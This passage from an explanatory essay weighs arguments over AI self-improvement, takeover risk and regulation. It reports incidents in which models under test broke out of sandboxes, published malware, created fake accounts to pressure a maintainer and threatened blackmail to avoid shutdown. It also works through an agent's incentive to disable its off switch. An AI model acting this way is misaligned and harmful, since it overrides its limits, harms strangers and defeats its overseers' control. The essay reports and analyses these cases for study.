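While people do the research, R depends on hiring. Suppose instead that AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of computers, and that software twice as good does twice as much research. R then rises in step with S, and the formula becomes:

growth rate of S = k × S^(a − b)

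If a is larger than b, the exponent is positive, so growth speeds up as the software improves. If a is smaller, growth slows down. If they are equal, the software keeps doubling at regular intervals.

In the first case below, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so each doubling of the software multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.5, or about 1.41. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 12/1.41, or about 8.5 months. In the second case, a is 0.5 and b is 1, so each doubling takes about 1.41 times as long as the one before.

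| Doubling | Time needed if a = 1, b = 0.5 | Time needed if a = 0.5, b = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 8.5 months | 17 months |
| Third | 6 months | 24 months |
| Fifth | 3 months | 4 years |
| Tenth | 16 days | 23 years |

In the accelerating case, all the doublings together take less than 41 months, however many there are. Taken literally, this means the software would become infinitely good in the fourth year. That won't happen, because a and b would change as the software approached some physical limit, but it could improve enormously before then. In the slowing case, the software still improves 32-fold in about the first 11 years, and someone who saw only the result might consider that a large improvement.

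### Which case are we in?

Past growth gives a rough estimate of a/b. If software's growth rate has been steady, R^a and S^b must have risen equally fast, since otherwise the fraction in the first formula would have changed. So a/b equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort, both measured in doublings per year.

Published estimates of both rates vary so widely that they are compatible with automated research either slowing down or speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues cite studies in which software efficiency grew 3-fold a year in the text-prediction stage of training and up to 10-fold across the whole process. Staff at the leading companies grew 2- to 3-fold a year, and the total supply of AI chips grew about 3.3-fold. If software improved 3-fold a year (1.58 doublings) while effort rose 3.3-fold (1.72 doublings), a/b would be 0.92 and automated research would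 slow down. If software improved 10-fold while effort rose 2.5-fold, a/b would be about 2.5 and research would speed up.

The simple model also assumes that better software brings an equal increase in research effort. Cunningham and colleagues instead estimate how much more productive AI research becomes when models gain one point on the Epoch Capabilities Index. They calculate that progress would sustain itself without extra people or computers if each point made research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the gain has been about 9 per cent per point since coding agents appeared. At that rate, a five-point improvement, which was Fable 5.2's lead over the previous record, would make research about 1.5 times as productive, whereas self-sustaining progress would require it to be about twice as productive.

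By this estimate, AI had not reached the threshold by September 2026. But Cunningham and colleagues call it a back-of-the-envelope calculation and add that the effect of each point has been growing. They don't rule out that AI will cross the threshold soon.

They also warn that a runaway could be narrow. AI might keep getting better at making AI software more efficient, where results can be tested quickly, without improving as fast at work such as running a business. Research would then advance quickly while most of the economy hardly changed. This would fit the gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks that today's models already show.

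### The part that doesn't speed up

Narayanan and Kapoor, who regard AI as a normal technology, emphasise bottlenecks. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026), they list limits on computing power, the need to collect data from real-world experiments, and obstacles that nobody has noticed yet because others come first. They apply Amdahl's law, a principle from 1960s computing which states that the part of a program that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole program can run.

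Suppose AI makes 80 per cent of research a hundred times faster and leaves the other 20 per cent as it was. A project that used to take 100 days would then take 20.8 days, 20 for the unchanged part and 0.8 for the faster part, which is about 4.8 times faster overall. Even if the faster part took no time, the whole project would be only five times faster.

Kapoor and Narayanan call the overall gain in such a world "small". That seems too dismissive, since a speed-up of 4.8 would fit ten years of progress into 25 months. The law rules out a runaway as long as the slow part stays at 20 per cent. But if AI learned to do more of the work and only 5 per cent stayed slow, the speed-up would be about 17, and with 1 per cent it would be about 50. The argument therefore depends on how good the reasons are for thinking that some part of research will stay slow.

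Experiments are a good candidate for the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 on experiments and other preliminary training, and the rest on final training runs. A test that occupies a thousand chips for a month takes a month whether a person or an AI designed it. AI could shorten this stage only by choosing more informative experiments, so that researchers need fewer. That takes judgement, and the two best studies of AI's research judgement seem to contradict each other.

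### Two rejected papers

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, developed what they call a shadow evaluation. They gave an AI agent the main question of a research paper that wasn't yet public, so the agent couldn't look up the answer. The researchers who wrote that paper, and had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's answer as if they were reviewing it for a leading conference.

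They did this with two papers. One was about the "personas" that a language model can adopt and how well people can control them. The other was about a method for detecting when a model that works on tables of data is given data unlike what it was trained on. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and graphics processors for its experiments.

The agents did all the engineering. They repaired faulty rented machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People had to fix a bug in the surrounding software, extend the deadline and ask for clearer writing, but they didn't help with the research. This surprised the project's collaborators, nearly all of whom had predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors.

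The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and close to their own early approaches. But the agents gave up on these ideas after small tests with hand-picked or artificial data. The personas agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent failed to build a detector and then argued that no detector of that kind could exist, which one reviewer called "a huge leap".

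The agents could send drafts to AI reviewers, and their own reviewing program never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. They responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Neither started again, although there was time and both finished with more than half of their money unspent. They also lost track of their instructions, and each submitted a paper longer than the conference allows. But they were honest, and dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them.

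Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that two papers are a very small sample, that the reviewers knew a machine had written them, and that the reviewers may have preferred their own way of answering the question. They also acknowledge that core members of the team were already known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is near, and they released the reviews so that others could judge. When they repeated one of the tests with a different company's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, most of the same failures appeared, except that this agent spent its whole budget in just over two days. The result dates from mid-2026 and may not hold for stronger models released since, such as Fable 5.2.

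### Better experiments than the experts

Two months later, *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) reported that a model had outdone human experts at choosing experiments. TasteVal consists of eight AI research tasks. In an example that was published but not used, the researcher, human or model, has to pick the best 500 million tokens of training text from a pool of 5 billion in nine languages. The researcher describes an experiment, a separate AI program writes and runs the code, and the researcher reads the results and decides what to try next. Since the same program does the coding for everyone, a model can't win by being a better programmer.

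Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, some of them recently from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt was the standard for judging the models. Experts and models each had 40 hours on one high-end graphics processor. If an expert needed all 40 hours to reach a certain score and a model reached it in 20, the model had used its computing time twice as efficiently.

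On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best human attempts. The 95 per cent interval is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, because results differed greatly between tasks. An AI attempt cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for a human expert's. The models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025, and every 14 months before that.

The efficiency figure makes progress look faster than final scores do. When Jaffe and Sherburn compared only the leading models' final scores in the same study, ignoring how quickly each model reached them, they found a steady doubling about every 15 months, with no acceleration. The models have become much quicker at reaching good results, but the results have not improved any faster than before.

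### How can both results be true?

Opus 5.5 is a better researcher than the older Opus 4.8, which failed the shadow evaluations, but that can't fully explain the different results, because Jaffe and Sherburn tested Opus 4.8 too. They found it about 0.84 times as efficient as the best experts, a difference that was not statistically significant. Practically the same model was therefore close to expert level in their study but received two clear rejections in the shadow evaluations.

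In TasteVal, somebody has already chosen the problem, gathered the data and decided how to measure success, and the researcher has to raise the score that each experiment produces. The agents in the shadow evaluations had to decide what would count as an answer, which data would make it convincing and when to abandon an approach. A person could be superb at raising a score and still have no idea how to make those decisions.

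One of Jaffe and Sherburn's additional experiments supports this explanation. They hid the scoring method on four tasks and gave two models only a description of the goal. The models' efficiency fell by roughly half, although with only four tasks the drop could be due to chance. Records of the main experiment show that the best human researchers first measured how much a result varied between repeated runs, and then ignored improvements smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated a run, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. The agents in the shadow evaluations likewise drew large conclusions from small tests.

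Judging which research is worth doing may be harder still. Anthropic's TASTE test contains 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research, and the task is to pick the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Other researchers agree with those choices about 77 per cent of the time, so the task is hard even for people, and a model trained to predict researchers' preferences would learn from rather noisy data.

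Sceptics could also point out that none of the 540 model submissions that Jaffe and Sherburn classified contained a new component. Most tuned a known method or combined several. But the experts' submissions contained no new components either, and 92 per cent of them also tuned or combined known methods. The tasks may not have called for anything more original. They can't show whether models or experts would do better when the field needs a new idea. It may need one if the remaining gaps come from how present systems learn.

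Whether the loop can run without people depends on how much of AI research resembles TasteVal. When Jaffe and Sherburn put their growth rate into a well-known forecasting model, with settings chosen by Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, the share of simulations in which improving research judgement alone produced a runaway rose from 51 to 88 per cent. The result assumes, among other things, that models are getting better at choosing problems as fast as they are at choosing experiments, and the shadow evaluations give some reason to doubt that. Jaffe and Sherburn call the figure a naive extrapolation and not a forecast.

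They also applied their result to the model of Cunningham and colleagues. With research fully automated, the loop sustained itself over most of the plausible range. When a third of the research budget still went to human researchers, the loop sustained itself only under the more favourable assumptions, and never when experiments took more than about 30 per cent of spending. As with Amdahl's law, a modest share of work that AI can't do can keep the loop from sustaining itself.

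### What the laboratories report

AI companies now publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Huamani reports that Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's model research and development in August 2026, up from practically none in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised. Claude collaborated closely with people, or played a larger role, on over 90 per cent of the research, but did none of it fully autonomously.

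These figures warrant some caution because Anthropic used its own model to grade its own model's contribution. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic sampled about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into categories. Claude then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grades. The rise from almost nothing to a quarter in six months is probably too large to be an artefact of this method, but the method may have skewed the exact percentage.

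The other figures mostly count activity, which doesn't necessarily produce an equal gain in progress. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produce eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. At OpenAI, agents do three days' work for every day a human researcher works, according to Kahn's *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026). They finish 46 per cent of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it expects the overall pace of research to lag behind such measures because there are many potential bottlenecks, and that people still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue.

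METR, an outside research organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. It concluded that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Readers also can't check much of it, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

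METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the findings as a sign that full recursive self-improvement may be less than a year away if the trend continues. That is possible, but a doubled pace fits the bottleneck view equally well. By Amdahl's law, if AI made half of research almost instantaneous and left the other half unchanged, research would run twice as fast and then stay at that pace. A second and third doubling, without a matching increase in staff or chips, would be much better evidence of runaway self-improvement.

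Together, these reports refute the claim that AI contributes nothing serious to its own improvement. El Louadi's finding of no sustained self-improvement, which covered the period up to November 2025, should now be stated more narrowly. AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, but nobody has shown that this process would keep accelerating without more people and computers.

### One in five, or better than even?

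On 27 November 2026, Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a podcast discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil doubts that AI could make perhaps ten years of progress in six months by using a fixed stock of computers and data more cleverly. He thinks the evidence for such a leap is too weak, and gives it a 10 to 20 per cent chance of happening within three years. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50 per cent, and considers it slightly more likely than not that AI research will be fully automated in 2027.

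They disagree partly about what will happen to AI's present weaknesses. Kokotajlo expects limits such as the need for vast amounts of data to disappear once automated researchers work on them. This would be a good answer to sceptics who treat those limits as permanent, but it assumes that AI can do the necessary research while it still has them. The failed papers suggest that AI may find this difficult, though the TasteVal trend suggests that the difficulty may not last long.

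Others who have studied the question give odds between these two or close to them. Paul Christiano heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board. He sees a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence able to overthrow the government will exist within a year (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). Such odds are judgements rather than measurements, and none of them can be ruled out while the values of a and b are disputed.

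Erdil's lower figure offers only limited support for the view that the warnings are overstated. He and Kokotajlo agreed that the gap between their probabilities isn't huge, and that society needs a workable plan in either case. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. In April 2025 he and a colleague told Patel that AGI would take another three decades, so he seems to have shortened his timeline considerably, although full automation and AGI may not be the same milestone.

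Premise 3 also doesn't require an explosion. If each improvement took longer than the last, AI could still pass the best human researchers after twenty years of ordinary progress. Slower progress would give people more time to notice and correct problems, which matters greatly for safety, but it would not keep AI at the human level. Erdil himself expects that AI in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online games shop, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed.

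## Could AI be catastrophic without being generally intelligent?

Suppose the sceptics are right about generality, and AI stays much as it is now for the next ten years, better than experts at some tasks and worse than a new employee at others. The early premises of the warning argument would then be false or wrong about timing. Premises 4 and 5, on conflicting goals and the means to prevail, could still hold in part, because a system can pursue a harmful goal effectively without matching people at everything. How bad the result could be depends on the system's goal, the abilities needed to cause the harm, and how much people have let the system control.

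### Does intelligence bring a wish to dominate?

Yann LeCun and the psychologist Steven Pinker have both argued that intelligence doesn't bring a desire for dominance. Many brilliant mathematicians, for example, have no wish to run their department. In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker treats intelligence as the ability to find means to an end, whatever that end may be. LeCun, writing with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador in *Scientific American* in 2019, traced the human drive for dominance to our evolution as a social species, a history that machines don't share.

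Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, argues in *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* (Persuasion, July 2026) that computers have no intentions beyond their instructions, so even a superintelligent one would wait for input. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, add that an agent's goal is stored outside the model, in the program that runs it. But companies run such programs on purpose, and a hack does the same harm wherever the attacker's goal is stored.

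The best-known reply to Pinker and LeCun accepts most of what they say. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that a system with almost any goal will tend to protect itself and gather resources unless its designers prevent it. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis develops the same idea. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (2025) retells his most famous example, in which a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips takes resources from everything else and fights the people who would stop it, even though it has no pride or wish to rule. Pinker's premise that intelligence doesn't determine goals is also very close to Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, and if it is true, we can't count on intelligence to make a machine kind.

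An agent's incentive to prevent its own shutdown depends on its training and the length of its task. Suppose an agent has to file 10 reports a day for 30 days and values nothing else, and there is a 20 per cent chance that its owners will switch it off after day 15. It can expect to file 0.8 × 300 + 0.2 × 150 = 270 reports. If it disables the switch, it will file 300, a gain of 30. But if training had also made it treat tampering with the switch as being as bad as losing 50 reports, it would leave the switch alone. An agent whose task takes ten minutes has little to gain from tampering.

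Omohundro and Bostrom are therefore right that ordinary goals give a system a reason to avoid shutdown, though its other values may outweigh that reason. The dispute is about whether developers can reliably instil those other values, and there is some evidence on this question.

Brookings describes a 2025 test in which a Claude model, placed in a fictional scenario, sometimes threatened to reveal a researcher's affair if he shut it down before it had finished its work. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic tested models from six developers for similar behaviour. It cites a case from outside the laboratory as a warning sign. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a popular charting library, rejected code from an autonomous agent, the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. Laboratory tests like these show that a model may use coercion to achieve an ordinary goal,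 but they are a poor guide to how often it would, because researchers design the situations to bring out bad behaviour.

Better average behaviour may not make a model safer overall. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model yet and also the one that probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk. Anthropic compares the model to a skilled mountain guide, who leads climbers to more dangerous places. If a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but does ten times the damage each time, the expected damage is five times as great.

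### When tests reached the real world

In the summer of 2026, several developers discovered that models being tested had entered real computer systems. Most of the tests were "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data.

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and entered Hugging Face's systems. An unreleased research model was mainly responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI concluded that the models had been trying to complete their cybersecurity tests, but also found evidence that training may have reinforced some of the behaviour. During one training run, agents had increasingly learned to probe and exploit parts of their environment.

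The disclosure prompted Anthropic to search 141,006 of its own test runs. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how Claude models broke into the systems of three outside organisations. Anthropic later found a fourth incident. The models had been told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

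In the incident that worried Anthropic most, Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software in a public library. Fifteen real systems installed it, and the model used what it obtained from one of them to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, it had reasoned that this would be "NOT okay" on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers' clocks showed the year as 2026.

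In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had apparently believed that everything was simulated. It withdrew that view in September, after its researchers had restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the run and edited the evidence it saw. Stronger signs that the surroundings were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now attributes the behaviour to recklessness and to biased reasoning, in which the model interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue.

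Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise because the company and the fictional target had the same name. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. An internal research model stopped once it realised its target was real, but it continued in most reruns.

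The UK's AI Security Institute had a similar accident. Between 25 and 28 July, it found 19 cases of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 test attempts, according to its paper (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no real-world harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports nine such runs out of 43 for Mythos 5. In the worst, the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer.

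The institute urged caution because its own test design had partly enabled the behaviour, but it also saw signs of "novel, potentially deceptive behaviors", The Record reports. When it replayed the scenario, the institute found that telling the model the target was a real and unrelated person did not reduce the rate of attacks (*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, 2026).

Kaplan thinks the Hugging Face affair supports his view. OpenAI had disabled the safeguards and told the model to look for advanced ways to break in. Once free, the model finished its task and reported the results. Riemer and Peter blame OpenAI's security governance and object to talk of an agent "going rogue" because it excuses the company. They are right about who is responsible. Anthropic likewise found no sign of goals beyond the assigned task in its four incidents.

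Mythos 5 tried to get money for a phone number, which it needed for an email address, which it needed for an account. It sought these things only as means to an end, which is Omohundro's argument on a small scale. Pointing out that the model was only doing its job doesn't answer that argument, because the paperclip machine never departs from its assigned task either. But Anthropic found no case in which Claude copied itself elsewhere, and the runs it studied don't show a model hoarding resources for later, which the paperclip story also requires.

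The incidents are weak evidence about superintelligence. Claude mostly used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords. The public library's security systems removed the malicious software after about an hour, and Hugging Face detected its intruders. The models were also running without their usual safeguards and had been told to attack something, so Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. Yet two of the organisations whose systems Claude entered hadn't noticed. The models fell well short of being able to do everything a person can, but they still harmed strangers whom nobody had asked them to attack.

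### Which abilities would a disaster need?

Cyberattacks require the least generality. A system has to find weaknesses and exploit them persistently, and most of this work is verifiable, since a login either succeeds or fails. A system could do this and still be unable to design a readable chart. In *Nobody Is Prepared for Superintelligent AI*, written with Andrea Miotti for the campaign group ControlAI, Bilge (2026) reports that OpenAI can no longer rule out "critical" cyber capabilities, the most dangerous rating on the company's own scale, in one of its systems.

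In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan accept that AI will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. But they note that, for years, automated tools have been far better than unaided people at finding software flaws. Although anyone could download these tools, they became mainly defensive because defenders have better access to their own systems. That is a good reason to expect software companies to cope, but a weaker reason to expect the same of a small hospital that is slow to install security updates.

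Kapoor and Narayanan point out that a biological attack requires materials, specialised equipment and practical skill that people acquire only in a laboratory, as well as knowledge. A model with an expert's knowledge of biology could not do the physical work itself, but it might supply the knowledge that a capable and malicious person lacked. Kaplan replies that the same AI could help to develop vaccines. That is true, but people would still have to test, manufacture and distribute a vaccine, while a contagious disease spreads on its own.

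Persuasion is the most disputed of these abilities. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained people at getting others to act against their own interests. They note that existing tests involve low stakes, such as persuading someone to give a £20 bonus to charity. If they are right, an AI would struggle to talk a guard into opening a vault, but it could still deceive people or pay them. Brookings describes an earlier test in which GPT-4 pretended to have poor eyesight to get a freelance worker to solve a CAPTCHA, which, as far as the worker knew, was not against their own interests.

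A jagged system could therefore have the abilities that some disasters require, especially if a person makes up for its weaknesses. But to take over permanently without human help, machines would have to keep power stations and chip factories running, deal with human resistance, and recover from their own mistakes for years. Nearly all of that is open-ended work, which present systems do worst. So if sceptics are right that AI lacks general intelligence, they have a good reason to discount the takeover that Bostrom feared, but not to discount an attack that kills a great many people.

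### Capability and power

Narayanan and Kapoor define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and distinguish it from capability. People today have much the same brains as their prehistoric ancestors but vastly more power, because of better tools and more knowledge. According to the warnings, rising capability will give AI power, and that power will lead to a loss of human control. Narayanan and Kapoor expect capability to keep rising, perhaps indefinitely, but they think people can prevent it from turning into dangerous power.

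Their methods come mostly from ordinary engineering. Under the principle of least privilege, a program gets only the access its task requires, so an agent that books travel can't also change the payroll. A circuit breaker shuts a system down when it crosses a set limit, and monitoring alerts a person when the system's behaviour changes. These measures work whatever the system's goals are. The 2026 incidents support this approach, since Anthropic believes none of its four would have happened if the test environments had been properly cut off from the internet.

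Kapoor and Narayanan also argue for resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. In biology, this includes screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help against any attacker, with or without AI. They prefer this to nonproliferation, which tries to keep powerful models out of most people's hands. Nuclear nonproliferation could rely on the scarcity of enriched uranium, but AI has no comparable bottleneck, and they estimate that freely downloadable models are only months behind the best closed ones. Restricting access would then delay wide availability by a few months, and society would still have to use that time to improve its defences.

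One reply is that people keep giving AI systems the access and authority that would make them powerful. An AI system doesn't need to seize control of a power grid if the operator has already given it control. Kaplan himself looks forward to AI that drives cars, flies planes and allocates scarce resources. In 2026 Anthropic began previewing a standard for agents that operate physical equipment in laboratories and factories.

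Narayanan and Kapoor concede part of this. They say there is always a temptation to remove human checks, and they admit that if a person has to approve every action, the approval tends to become a rubber stamp or the company loses business to a less careful rival. But they expect careless companies to lose out in the market, and cite self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, prospered, while Cruise lost its licence and fell behind.

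That example works because everyone can see a crash. With social media, as they acknowledge, harms are hard to trace to a product, and neither markets nor regulators have done much. Their essay also leaves out military AI, which is a large omission in an argument about who will hold power. A government may give a military system authority precisely because a rival has done so.

They also argue that a dangerous system would never get that far. A robot that stole paperclips from a shop because its owner wanted them quickly would fail its first trial, and its makers would redesign it. The evidence is mixed. Anthropic's pre-release checks did not reveal how severely misaligned Mythos 5 was. In a later simulation of that incident, Mythos 5 took seriously harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with roughly 30 per cent for two newer models. Redesign does seem to help, but few employers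 would accept a 30 per cent rate of serious harm in such situations.

### Regulate it, restrain the companies, or stop?

People who agree that superintelligence doesn't exist still disagree about what governments should do. Kaplan wants standards, testing and approval for powerful systems, and limits on how people may use them. He opposes a ban on superintelligence, arguing that nobody can ban what doesn't exist. This is wrong as a general rule, since many countries ban human reproductive cloning, although no cloned person is known to exist.

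His argument about definitions is better. A cloned baby is easy to define, but no clear line separates research on superintelligence from other advanced AI research, so an effective ban might have to stop nearly all of it. He also doubts that satellites could enforce a ban, because they may not show whether a large data centre is training a model or streaming films. Inspectors inside the building could probably tell, but governments would have to agree to let them in.

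Newport agrees with Kaplan that superintelligence is out of reach, but he wants governments to intervene in the companies pursuing it. He compares OpenAI's hacking experiments to releasing a fleet of experimental self-driving cars onto a motorway in the hope that one will avoid crashing long enough to win a contest. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, he argues that restraining OpenAI and Anthropic would leave most AI research untouched, including work on proteins and self-driving cars.

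His diagnosis may be too narrow. He blames the odd beliefs of a few companies, but CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026) report similar accidents at other companies. Commercial rivalry or poor security would explain these accidents just as well. Rules about how companies test dangerous systems would help in either case, and people can support them without believing in superintelligence.

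Miotti proposes an international treaty to ban superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares want development to stop. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute statement that Yudkowsky and Soares co-wrote, gives human extinction as the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods. If that is true, a halt is plainly justified, and making society more resilient would accomplish very little against an opponent far more capable than us. But the case for a halt depends on nearly all of the argument behind the warnings. The summer's hacking accidents alone are a much stronger reason to seal test environments than to stop AI development.

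Kapoor and Narayanan object that enforcing such a halt would require ever wider government control over what people may build, publish and research. They recall that the United States once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, but later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. They admit that their own alternative, resilience, depends on many agencies doing patient, unglamorous work, and that the US federal government has done little of it. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) says resilience is still the most neglected defence.

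### How small a risk is worth acting on?

Some supporters of precaution say that the probability of catastrophe needn't be high to justify it, because so much is at stake. Expected loss, the probability of a harm multiplied by its size, makes this argument precise.

About 8 billion people are alive. Bensinger and colleagues quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who called a 10 per cent chance that AI wipes out humanity within 20 years a reasonable number. Take a much lower figure, 1 per cent, and suppose that a treaty would remove only a tenth of the risk. The probability of extinction then falls by 0.1 percentage points, and the expected saving is:

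0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 lives

Suppose the treaty also delays new medicines, and a million people die as a result. By this calculation it is still well worth having. The expected number of lives saved would equal the number lost if the treaty reduced the risk by 1,000,000/8,000,000,000, or 1 in 8,000. Since the treaty removes a tenth of the risk, the original risk would only have to exceed 1 in 800 for the treaty to be worthwhile. On these assumptions, someone who is 99.8 per cent sure that the warnings are wrong should support the treaty.

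The usual objection is that this reasoning could justify almost any policy. If we also count 10 quadrillion people who might live in the future, then cutting the risk of extinction by one part in a trillion is worth 10,000 lives, and anyone can invent a story in which a policy cuts the risk slightly. The same reasoning can also support opposite policies. Kaplan suggests that AI could help protect us from asteroids, pandemics and climate change. If delaying AI raised those risks by 0.1 percentage points, the treaty's whole benefit would disappear.

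Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the calculation because they think nobody can reliably estimate the risk of an AI catastrophe. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from millions of earlier accidents, but nobody has a comparable record of AI catastrophes or a reliable model of how one would happen. Forecasters' estimates therefore differ by a factor of ten or more, and nobody knows for certain whether a given restriction would lower the risk or raise it. They add that a liberal state shouldn't restrict people's freedom based on controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

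These objections are decisive against probabilities invented to fit enormous stakes, and against calculations that count the risks of only one policy. They are weaker against a risk of a few per cent that many well-informed people take seriously. Most people would refuse to board a plane with a 1 per cent chance of crashing, even if the engineers disagreed about the exact figure. But a government that stops AI development takes on other risks, unlike a passenger who stays at home.

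Narayanan and Kapoor's own example suggests that a sensible first step is to gather more evidence. In early 2025, astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further observations settled the question. Research on whether models deceive their testers or resist correction could similarly raise or lower estimates of the risk from AI, though probably less decisively.

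Some precautions are also worth taking whichever estimate is right. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor et al., 2025) sets out measures that people on both sides of the dispute can accept. These would keep AI from controlling critical systems on its own, require independent audits of developers, and prevent AI from improving itself unmonitored. Keeping AI agents out of a hospital's computers, for example, makes the hospital safer both from a badly configured test and from any future superintelligence.

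## Can track records, expert surveys or motives settle the dispute?

Few people can check the arguments about self-improvement or misalignment themselves, so many judge the dispute by who is speaking. They side with whoever was right last time, with the majority of experts, or against whoever stands to profit.

### Predictions that have fallen due

In 1965, the year Good described the intelligence explosion, Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. Simon was a founder of AI research and later won the Nobel prize in economics. Yet in 1985 computers could do very little of that work, and sceptics have quoted his prediction ever since.

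Skeptics also have an awkward case in their record. In "Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence," a 1965 report for RAND, Hubert Dreyfus mentioned that a ten-year-old had beaten a chess program. He argued that strong players notice the promising part of the board before they calculate anything, and that a program that only calculated would have too many possible moves to consider. In 1967 a program called Mac Hack beat Dreyfus himself. He replied that he had described the programs of the time and had never said that no computer could play well. That is a fair defense of his remark about the ten-year-old. But his broader argument gave people a reason to doubt that a program could win mainly by calculating, and Deep Blue later beat the world champion largely that way.

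More recent predictions are easier to score when they come with a date or name a task:

| When | Who | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Yann LeCun | No model trained only on text, however large, will learn that pushing a table moves the things on it | Wrong: chatbots could answer such questions by 2023 |
| March 2024 | Gary Marcus | The year will bring seven to ten models at GPT-4's level and no massive advance | Mostly right, though new "reasoning" models appeared that autumn |
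| April 2024 | Elon Musk | AI will be smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025 | Wrong |
| March 2025 | Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic | AI will write 90 per cent of code in three to six months | Wrong for the industry as a whole |
| October 2025 | Sam Altman, head of OpenAI | OpenAI aims to have an AI "research intern" by September 2026 | Arguable: its agents finished 46 per cent of delegated research tasks that take a person two to four hours |

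The company leaders mostly predicted advances too early. Marcus did well by predicting that one particular year would disappoint people. LeCun named something he said a language model would never learn, and that prediction did badly. Five predictions are a tiny sample, and people remember forecasts that were spectacularly right or wrong, so the table can't show which side is more reliable overall.

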